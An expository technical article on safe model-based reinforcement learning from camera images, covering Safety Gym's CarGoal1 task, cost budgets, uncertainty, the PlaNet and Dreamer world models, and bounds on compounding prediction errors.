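# Uncertainty-aware and Bayesian exploration for safe model-based reinforcement learning from pixels

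## Learning to act from images, and what safety means there

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. An agent whose only sensor is a camera has to make these predictions from pixels. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm that applies no matter how much reward the harmful behaviour would bring. Learned predictions are sometimes wrong, and an agent that trusts a wrong one can do damage. Much of the research therefore concerns uncertainty, meaning whether the agent can tell when its predictions are reliable.

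One example is CarGoal1, a task in Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 and that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small car with two separately powered wheels must drive across a flat floor to a goal area. When it gets there, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The car can drive through them, but every step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout, and Ray and colleagues allow an average cost of 25 per episode. Their agents sensed objects through a simulated lidar. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) instead gave the agent colour images of 64×64 pixels from the robot's point of view.

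The state $s_t$ is everything at step $t$ that affects what happens next: the car's position and velocity, and the positions of the hazards and the goal. Instead of the state, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here one image of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours). Its action $a_t$ is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the wheels, and its policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to pick actions. The reward $r_t$ is a small bonus for moving towards the goal, plus a further one for arriving. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

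The image leaves out much of the state. It does not show a hazard behind the car, and a single frame does not show speed. Because of this partial observability, the agent has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. Partial observability had a large effect in PointPush1, another Safety Gym task, where a robot pushes a box to a goal and the box blocks its view of that goal. The agent of As and colleagues hardly learned the task, but when they made the box partly transparent, the same algorithm solved it within the cost limit.

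Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. If a car's model stores the direction of the goal but not a hazard that has just left the frame, it will still predict reward quite well.

### Why fewer trials means less harm

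A model-free learner adjusts its policy directly from the rewards and costs of its real actions. A model-based learner uses the same experience to fit a model $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action using adjustable parameters $\theta$. It can then try out behaviour inside the model. With images, the model first has to infer a state from the history, and the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its definition of a world model for partly observed settings. As and colleagues used a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a network that condenses the history into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts later latent states from it.

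Practice inside a learned model causes no real harm. In the experiments of As and colleagues, the agent's policy trained on about 12 million simulated steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps. They stopped training on CarGoal1 after one million real steps, whereas the standard protocol for the model-free baselines runs to ten million. This should matter because, as Ray and colleagues had already observed, a standard model-free learner that stores no past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

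On CarGoal1, the model-based agent caused about one and a half times as much harm per training step as PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method with an adjustable penalty for harm. It still caused less harm in total because it trained for fewer steps. With ten times as many steps, PPO-Lagrangian does between six and seven times as much harm overall.

It is less certain that a model always saves trials. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues, who used a model-free method to teach a physical four-legged robot to walk forward in 20 minutes. By contrast, the world model in *WorldSample* (2026) cut the real steps needed for 95% success by half on an insertion task and by a third on a sorting task. Other model-based methods in the same comparison did much worse, particularly where their generated trajectories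 were poor. The saving therefore depends on the model being good enough, as does the agent's safety.

### What a cost budget limits

The usual way to state the car's problem is a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that Altman set out in 1999. It keeps reward and harm apart. Each step yields a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

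where both averages are over episodes in the real environment and $d$ is the budget. For the car, $d = 25$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this limit on expected total cost among the most popular formulations in the field.

One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each harmful step. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that gives the right behaviour at the end of training does not ensure it during training.

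When the cost is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere, the budget also limits a probability. Let $N$ be the number of steps that the car spends in hazards during an episode. If it enters a hazard at all, $N$ is at least 1, so the chance of entering can never exceed the average of $N$:

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le d.$$

With $d = 25$ this is no help, since a probability can't exceed 1. The car's budget does limit the average chance of being in a hazard at any one step to 25/1,000, or 2.5%. To hold the chance of ever entering a hazard to 1%, one would have to set $d = 0.01$.

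*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the tolerated probability of an unsafe episode, $\delta$, into the cost. In an episode of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total may not exceed zero. This is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$, where $N$ is the number of unsafe steps. The condition keeps the probability of an unsafe episode within $\delta$, but it is stricter than necessary. A car that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 50 steps meets a 1% target on probability, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, fifty times the limit. The limits on probability and on expected unsafe steps coincide when harm can happen only once, as when a crash ends the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that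 the expected total cost of such a crash equals its probability.

An average can also hide bad episodes. The car keeps to its budget if it spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode, but also if it spends 500 steps there in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest. The difference matters for a robot working among people. For this reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that total cost passes a threshold. Such limits are harder to work with, partly because a small error in the model can push enough episodes across the threshold to change whether a policy meets the limit. This is awkward for an agent that has to judge its policies by a learned model, and the methods for camera images have mostly continued to limit the average.

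A cost budget limits only the harms that the cost function counts. In CarGoal1, for example, the car can knock over a fragile vase without adding to the cost. Critics have used similar reasoning to argue that constrained reinforcement learning moves the problem of specifying what we want into the cost function without solving it. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent a cost function from examples, as they can a reward. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over from one task to another better than a reward would.

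### After training, during training, and somewhere new

"Safe" can mean that the final policy stays within the budget, that the agent stayed within it throughout training, or that the agent will stay within it in situations unlike those it has seen. Papers do not always specify which definition they use, and evidence for one kind of safety is weak evidence for the others.

A final policy can meet its cost budget even if the agent exceeded that budget during training. On CarGoal1, the final policy of As and colleagues had an average cost of 23.1 per episode, within the budget of 25. Over the whole of training, however, the agent averaged 0.036 units of cost per step, or 36 per 1,000 steps, which is over the budget. The same happened in five of their six tasks. The exception was PointPush1, where the robot learned almost nothing. They report that theirs was the only agent in the comparison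 to satisfy the constraints in all six tasks, but this claim is about the finished policies, and they name safety *during* learning as an open question.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the stronger requirement: the policy $\pi_n$ that the agent uses in training episode $n$ must have an expected cost of at most $d$ for every $n$, including the first. Vignola and colleagues observe that many methods for constrained problems are safe only once learning has converged. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has no grounds for calling any policy safe, so they assume a rough initial model with a known bound on its error, and at least one starting policy that stays within the budget, with some margin, in every environment consistent with that bound. An agent that begins with random actions, as the one on CarGoal1 could, has no assurance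 of staying within the budget.

Safety Gym shuffles the layout in every episode, so the car cannot pass by memorising a route, but all the layouts come from the same generator. Passing is therefore little evidence that the car could handle a floor with twice as many hazards, and even less that it could handle dusk, when the same scene gives the camera different pixels. Inputs that differ from the training data in this way are called out-of-distribution. As a modest test, Ray and colleagues suggest training an agent on the sparser version of a task and then moving it to the denser one. Formal guarantees do not remove the problem either. Wang and colleagues stress that a guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions about the world and its disturbances, and that uncertainty estimates can themselves get worse when the data shift.

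### Exploration and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can only learn what an action does from experience that bears on it, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. A car that tries everything will drive through many hazards, but if it only repeats what it knows, it may never find the short way around one. Whether an uncertain action is worth the risk depends on why its result is uncertain.

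Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the agent has. For example, the car's simulator runs for a random number of internal steps before it sends the next image, so the same wheel command moves the car a varying distance. With more trials the agent could learn the spread of those distances, but it still couldn't predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and experience can reduce it. Early in training, the car may never have turned sharply at full speed, so the agent can't predict how wide the turn will be, but it could learn this from a few attempts. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty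 about the word.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra measurement can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point. Robots that rely on cameras often face this situation. No amount of training data will let a robot car tell from the current image alone whether there is a hazard behind it in this particular layout, but it can find out by turning round. Some researchers think these two categories are too coarse. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities that have all been called "epistemic", and argues that some popular measures estimate reducible uncertainty badly. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to explore, provided one checks which quantity a method computes.

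Bayesian methods represent epistemic uncertainty by keeping many models in play. The agent starts with a prior $p(\theta)$, which says how plausible each possible model is before any data. Experience $\mathcal{D}$ then raises the weight of models that predicted it well and lowers the rest, and the new weights are the posterior over models, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. To make a prediction, the agent averages over them:

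$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are only two models of a sharp turn beside a hazard. The car ends up in the hazard 10% of the time under the first model and 90% under the second. The prior gives them equal weight, so the average predicted risk is 50%. The car tries the turn once and stays clear. The first model's weight rises to 0.9, and the predicted risk falls to 18%. With enough further turns of the same sort, the predicted risk would settle near 10%, and this remaining risk is aleatoric.

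Before the first attempt, a single model that gave a flat 50% would have made the same prediction. But an agent with that model would have learned nothing from one more turn, while the other agent learned a great deal. An agent that keeps only the average prediction can't tell these two cases apart, so it also needs to record how much the plausible models disagree. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a world model that contains a large neural network, so As and colleagues approximate it. They also assume that the environment's true behaviour is among the models the posterior covers. If it isn't, those models can all agree and still be wrong.

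## Learning a latent dynamics model and planning in it

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) that As and colleagues later used for the car. The paper's agent, PlaNet (Deep Planning Network), learns to predict the results of its actions from camera images. At every step, it searches predicted futures for the best next action.

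PlaNet checks thousands of action sequences per decision, so each prediction must take little compute. SimPLe, an early model-based agent for Atari games, predicted directly in pixel space (*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). PlaNet instead predicts the next latent state and needs to generate images only while training its model.

### A latent state with two parts

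The latent state consists of $h_t$, a list of 200 numbers that the model computes without randomness, and $z_t$, a list of 30 numbers that it draws at random. Five learned functions connect them to the actions, images and rewards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prediction:}\quad & z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
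\text{image model:}\quad & o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{reward model:}\quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory is a recurrent neural network that updates $h_t$ from the previous latent state and action. Before the new image arrives, the model predicts a mean and a spread for each of the 30 random numbers. The encoder then uses the image to correct these predictions. From the resulting latent state, the image model reconstructs the pixels and the reward model predicts the reward.

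While the car drives, the encoder keeps the latent state consistent with the camera images. When the agent predicts what would happen if it turned left, it has no future images to encode, so it draws $z_t$ from the model's prediction, feeds it into the memory with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called an imagined rollout.

Papers on the RSSM call the encoder's distribution the "posterior" and the prediction the "prior". Both are distributions over the latent state under one fixed model, so this "posterior" is different from the posterior over models, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$.

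Hafner and colleagues compared the RSSM with versions whose state was purely random or purely deterministic. A purely random state does not easily retain information over several steps, because each step adds fresh noise. In theory the model could learn to set the noise to zero for some state variables, but training may not find that solution. With a purely deterministic state, the model can predict only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its inaccuracies. Both parts mattered on all six test tasks, and the agent did not learn without the random part.

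Hafner and colleagues offer two possible reasons for that last result. The camera doesn't show part of the starting situation, so the tasks look random to the agent. The noise might also act as a safety margin, since a plan has to score well in spite of it. But the model learns the amount of noise from situations in the data, and nothing makes any such margin grow where data are scarce.

### Training on one-step predictions

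A good model gives high probability to the images and rewards that the agent actually received. To compute that probability exactly, one would have to add up every latent sequence that could have produced them, which isn't feasible. PlaNet therefore samples latent states from the encoder and maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\underbrace{\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{surprise}}\Big].$$

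The reconstruction term is high when the model can rebuild the image and the reward from the latent state. PlaNet uses Gaussian distributions with fixed variance, so maximizing this term amounts to minimizing the squared error on every pixel and on the reward. This forces the latent state to keep the information in the image.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, here the encoder's inference from the image and the model's earlier prediction. For one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu_q$ is the encoder's mean and $\mu_p$ is the model's. A prediction that misses by one standard deviation gives a penalty of 0.5, and one that misses by two gives a penalty of 2. The penalty trains the model to predict the next latent state and discourages the encoder from storing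 unpredictable details. In PlaNet, the penalty applies only above 3 units, so small disagreements go uncorrected.

Squared error on pixels gives small hazards little weight, which is a drawback for safety. A distant hazard that covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a frame makes up about 0.5% of what the model has to reconstruct, so the model can do well while blurring it away. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that reconstruction in general lets large, irrelevant backgrounds dominate the training signal at the expense of small objects that matter. The paper introduces a test set in which the important objects are much smaller than usual, for example a target shrunk to a third of its size. Its model, which does not reconstruct images, made substantial gains there.

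The KL penalty also compares each prediction only with the next image, but the planner needs predictions many steps ahead. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also predict perfectly over many steps, but a model of limited capacity has to compromise, and the best compromise for one step may not be the best for twelve. Hafner and colleagues devised latent overshooting to address this. It starts from the encoder's latent state $d$ steps ago, rolls the model forward without images, and applies the KL penalty between the predicted state and the state the encoder infers now, averaged over all distances $d$ from 1 to $D$. Because it compares latent states, it requires no extra images.

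Latent overshooting substantially improved several of the other models tested, but it slightly reduced the RSSM's performance, and the final PlaNet agent does not use it. PlaNet therefore plans with long rollouts from a model whose stochastic part was trained only on one-step comparisons. Later tests showed that RSSM rollouts can drift towards familiar states.

### Searching for a plan

PlaNet chooses its actions with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that needs only the ability to score a candidate. At each decision it works as follows:

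1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over sequences of 12 actions, with mean 0 and spread 1 for every action.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences from it.
3. For each sequence, sample one imagined rollout from the current latent state and add up the predicted mean rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and set the mean and spread of the distribution to theirs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then output the mean of the first action.

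The agent carries out that one action, receives a new image, updates its latent state and starts the search again from mean 0 and spread 1. Replanning after every observation is called model-predictive control. It lets the agent change its plan when events differ from its predictions, but only after those events have happened.

Each decision takes 10,000 rollouts, or about 120,000 predicted steps. PlaNet also repeats every chosen action two to eight times, depending on the task, so a plan covers 24 to 96 simulator steps. When Hafner and colleagues planned with the true simulator instead of the learned model on a running task, scores ranged from 132 to 837 depending on the planner's settings. The best horizon was near 8 actions. A horizon of 6 was too short, and much longer ones did worse because there were too many sequences to search.

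One rollout per sequence was enough for these tasks, and Hafner and colleagues preferred to use the computation to try more sequences. But a single rollout is less reliable for detecting rare harm. Suppose the model gives a sequence a 10% chance of taking the car into a hazard. Nine times out of ten, the sampled rollout misses the hazard, and the sequence gets the same score as a harmless one. Keeping the top 100 then favours sequences whose rollouts happened to miss the hazard. The planner also averages the best sequences and carries out the first action of that average, but never scores the average itself. If half of the best sequences pass a hazard on the left and half on the right, their average leads straight into it. Further rounds will often settle on one side, but the algorithm doesn't check that they have.

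### Results from a thousand episodes

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. The agent received only 64×64-pixel camera images. In the cartpole task, it has to swing up a pole on a cart that can leave the frame, so it must remember where the cart went. In the walker task, a simulated robot first has to stand up, and its collisions with the ground are hard to predict. Two tasks give a reward only on success. The highest possible score on each task is 1,000.

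The PlaNet paper compared its method with published results for two model-free methods. A3C learned from readings of the body's joints, while D4PG, the strongest model-free method at the time, learned from images. The last column below gives the same planner's scores when it used the true simulator.

| Task | A3C, 100,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | Planner with true simulator |
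|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 558 | 862 | 821 | 850 |
| Reacher | 285 | 967 | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah run | 214 | 524 | 662 | 656 |
| Finger spin | 129 | 985 | 700 | 825 |
| Cup catch | 105 | 980 | 930 | 993 |
| Walker walk | 311 | 968 | 951 | 994 |

PlaNet beat A3C on every task and came close to D4PG on most. Hafner and colleagues estimated from D4PG's published learning curves that it needed, on average, about 200 times as many episodes as PlaNet to reach PlaNet's final score. The ratio ranged from 40 on the reacher task to more than 500 on the cheetah task. Training PlaNet took 10 to 20 hours on one GPU. These tasks don't measure harm, so the experiments can't show how much safer learning would be with fewer episodes.

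The last column helps to separate errors of the model from limits of the planner. On the finger task, a perfect model would have raised PlaNet's score by 125 points, still 160 short of D4PG, which doesn't plan ahead. On the cheetah task, PlaNet scored no lower with the learned model than it would have with a perfect one. Hafner and colleagues also froze the trained model and trained small networks to predict the body's positions and velocities from its latent states. The latent states contained most of this information, and the model could predict it beyond the planning horizon.

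In another experiment, every training episode came from random actions instead of planned ones. Scores dropped on all tasks, and on cartpole, finger and walker the agent needed its own planned episodes to succeed. A plausible explanation is that random actions rarely lift a pole or keep a walker upright, so the model never learns what happens in those states. An agent that learns from its own planned episodes has to act in situations where its model has little data, which is when safety is most at risk. A different version of the agent picked the best of 1,000 random action sequences without refining them, and it did worse on every task.

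### One set of weights

PlaNet has no cost signal or cost budget. One could add a network that predicts cost alongside the one that predicts reward, and the planner could then reject action sequences whose predicted cost exceeds a budget. The harder problem is that PlaNet has no way to estimate how reliable either prediction is.

The random part $z_t$ lets the model represent several possible futures, but all of them come from a single set of weights, $\hat\theta$. PlaNet predicts with $p(\cdot \mid \hat\theta)$ alone and does not average over plausible models. The spread of $z_t$ therefore represents the model's estimate of randomness in the world, including the effects of anything the camera does not capture, rather than uncertainty about the weights.

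Suppose the car has not yet tried the sharp turn at full speed. The network still outputs a mean and a spread for the outcome, but training adjusted both only in situations that the data contain, so for the fast turn they are extrapolations. The spread may be small, in which case all 10,000 rollouts will predict that the car makes a turn it can't make. Hafner and colleagues list "overconfident predictions outside of the training distribution" among the difficulties of planning with learned models. Their agent, PlaNet, keeps no posterior over models, though a later Bayesian version does.

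PlaNet explores randomly rather than looking for the experience that would correct its model. It starts with five episodes of random actions, then collects one more episode after every 100 training updates, adding Gaussian noise of spread 0.3 to each planned action. The noise is the same whether or not the agent knows a situation well, and whether the car is in open space or at the edge of a hazard.

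### From planning to a policy trained in imagination

Searching afresh for every action is slow, and a plan of 12 actions leaves out any reward that comes later. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented a successor, Dreamer, which keeps the RSSM but replaces the search with two more networks. An actor chooses an action from the latent state, and a value network estimates the reward still to come.

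Both learn from imagined rollouts. Dreamer takes latent states from stored episodes and rolls the model forward 15 steps from each, with the actor choosing the actions. It then works backwards through the rollout and gives each step $\tau$ the target

$$R_\tau = r_\tau + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{\tau+1} + \lambda R_{\tau+1}\big],$$

where $r_\tau$ is the predicted reward, $v_{\tau+1}$ is the value network's estimate for the next state, $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to that estimate. At the end of the rollout, the value estimate stands in for everything beyond it. The value network learns to match these targets. Every step of the rollout is a differentiable function, so Dreamer can calculate how a small change in the actor's weights would change the targets, and it adjusts the weights to raise them.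 The world model stays fixed meanwhile.

On 20 image-based tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG had reached 786 after 100 million steps. Part of the gap between Dreamer and PlaNet may come from the setup. Hafner and colleagues repeated each action twice on all tasks, whereas PlaNet had previously used four or eight repeats on some, so its 12-action plans covered less time on those tasks. Dreamer also trained faster, taking about 3 hours per million steps compared with 11 for PlaNet. As and colleagues trained the car's policy the same way.

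Once trained, Dreamer's actor chooses an action directly from each latent state, without rollouts. PlaNet predicts the outcome of an action before taking it, so a designer could add a check at that point. In Dreamer, an error in the model shapes the policy during training, and the agent makes no later prediction that could expose it. Exploration is still undirected, with five random episodes followed by noise of spread 0.3 added to the actor's choices.

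### The leading world models in 2026

According to *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), the Dreamer and TD-MPC families are widely regarded as the state of the art for control from images. A third group of models predicts the features of pretrained image networks.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which is still built around an RSSM but uses categories instead of continuous numbers for the random part. It splits the KL penalty in two, with a weight of 1 for moving the prediction towards the encoder and 0.1 for moving the encoder towards the prediction. With one configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It explores using a small bonus for varied actions, which again does not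 depend on the model's uncertainty. R2-Dreamer keeps the RSSM and drops the image reconstruction. Morihira and colleagues found it competitive with DreamerV3 on standard tasks and 1.59 times as fast to train.

Dreamer 4, the subject of *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), replaces the RSSM with transformers. It learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes that model as accurate enough to train policies purely in imagination, but slower to sample from. An agent that practises only in imagination can't collect data on anything the recordings leave out.

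*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains its model to predict the encoder's next latent state, the reward and the long-term value, without reconstructing images. At each step, it plans with a relative of the cross-entropy method that takes a weighted average of candidate action sequences. Some candidates come from a learned policy, and each one's score includes the estimated value beyond the planning horizon. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 tasks with a single configuration, though they mention only ten control tasks with image inputs.

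TD-MPC2's latent dynamics are deterministic. PlaNet failed without a random component in its dynamics, so the need for one seems to depend on the rest of the design. TD-MPC2 trains an ensemble of five separate value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates as its training target to counter overestimation, but it has only one dynamics model. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a successor, Newt, which trains one such model on hundreds of tasks and takes language instructions.

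Which family performs better depends on the test. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), DreamerV3 scored 2 points on a simulated humanoid walking task, while TD-MPC2 scored 643 and four newer planning methods scored between 867 and 947. Park and colleagues also found that TD-MPC2 learned faster than DreamerV3 on six control tasks. When they then changed backgrounds, lighting and camera positions without retraining, DreamerV3 did slightly better, averaging 635 against TD-MPC2's 599.

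The third group includes DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Both freeze a pretrained image network, DINOv2, and learn only to predict how actions change its features. They need no reward. The user supplies a goal image, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal image. *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026) ran both on a pushing task, again with the cross-entropy method as the planner. It also tested LeWM, which plans towards a goal image in the same way but learns its own features.

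A latent dynamics model can support high scores without predicting well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) rolled out DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on recorded actions and compared the predicted latent states with those the encoder inferred from the real observations. On cartpole with camera images, DreamerV3's predictions ten steps ahead explained 64% of the variation, and TD-MPC2's explained 30%. Both figures were above 95% when the models received the true positions and velocities instead. Much of the difficulty lay in recovering velocity from images. LeWM reached 97% from images, but its planner earned only 151 points because swinging up the pole requires accurate predictions over more than ten steps.

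DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve their tasks despite such errors. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics alone. Performance from images fell sharply on cartpole and on a pendulum task, so the networks trained on reward had been compensating for a poor model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested only three simple, deterministic tasks and present the results as counterexamples, not as a general claim about all world models. Still, an agent that must also predict harm can't rely on the same compensation, because networks trained on reward alone learn nothing about costs that the reward leaves out.

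## How model error leads to unsafe plans

A world model can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learned from images of the scene and steering commands, but its training data did not include the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicted the result of driving into the rectangle, the imagined car reached it and then jumped to a safe place. A planner that relies on this model will rate a route through the rectangle as safe.

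The last predicted image looks like an ordinary training image, so checking only the predicted states would miss the error. Seo and colleagues therefore built a safety filter that checks each transition.

In this example the model had no data on the event that mattered. But a model can also produce a dangerous plan when each of its errors is small.

### Small errors over many steps

In an imagined rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. Suppose that the model's next state is never more than a distance $e$ from the true one when it starts from the true state. Suppose also that the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that if two states are a distance $x$ apart, its predictions from them for the same action are at most $Lx$ apart. Write $f$ for the true dynamics, $\hat f$ for the model, and $\delta_k$ for the distance between the true state $s_k$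 and the predicted state $\hat s_k$ after $k$ steps. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta_{k+1} &= \|\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\| \\
&\le \|\hat f(\hat s_k, a_k) - \hat f(s_k, a_k)\| + \|\hat f(s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\| \\
&\le L\,\delta_k + e.
\end{aligned}
$$

The rollout starts from the true state, so $\delta_0 = 0$, and after $H$ steps

$$\delta_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

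With $e = 0.01$, $L = 1.2$ and $H = 12$, the bound is about 0.40. If the unit is a metre, a model accurate to a centimetre at each step could misplace the car by about 40 centimetres at the end of a 12-step plan. With $L = 1$, the errors add up without growing, to at most 12 centimetres. With $L = 0.8$, the total error stays below 5 centimetres however long the plan is.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for random dynamics, in which $L$ can be the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, but elsewhere it can be far too pessimistic because it assumes the maximum stretching at every step. With the figures above, the bound at 50 steps is 455 metres, which is too large to be useful for a robot on a floor a few metres wide.

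In practice, how fast prediction error grows depends strongly on the environment. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simulated systems that either damped or amplified disturbances. The error soon levelled off in the stable systems. It grew rapidly as the systems approached instability, and beyond that point it diverged too fast to plot. Training on multi-step predictions may not be enough to prevent this, as *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that such training alone did not stop the drift in an unstable system.

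The bound also requires an $e$ that holds for every state and action the rollout visits, whereas a training loss averages error over the data. In the purple rectangle, the one-step error was as large as the jump. With images, there is also no fixed way to convert a distance of 0.40 between two latent states into metres.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, instead bound the effect of model error on the return:

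$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - C, \qquad C = \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(2\epsilon_\pi + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\Big).$$

Here $\eta[\pi]$ is the policy's true expected return, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$, $\hat\eta[\pi]$ is its expected return in the model, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model's one-step error $\epsilon_m$ is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any event. The term $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The model's error is divided by $1-\gamma$ twice because the gap between the predicted and true distributions can grow by $\epsilon_m$ at every step, and the bound sums the resulting errors in reward over all steps.

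If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_m = 0.01$ and the policy is unchanged, $C$ is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. If the policy has also changed by 0.01, $C$ grows to 598. The same inequality with costs in place of rewards limits how far the true cost can exceed the predicted cost, but it is just as uninformative with these figures. The model would need a one-step error of about 0.0005 to guarantee a prediction within 10 points of the true value.

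Asadi and colleagues point out that total variation equals 1, its maximum, whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close together they are. A model that predicts a single position for the car, a millimetre from the true one, therefore counts as completely wrong.

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound for short rollouts that branch off from real states. Under this bound, the best rollout length is zero, which means not using the model at all. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that the analysis does not match the rollouts the algorithm actually uses. Janner and colleagues found experimentally that models trained on more data lost less accuracy as the policy changed, and a bound that includes the measured rate of this loss does favour short rollouts. On a simulated hopping task, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse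 than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Their agent received measured states, not images.

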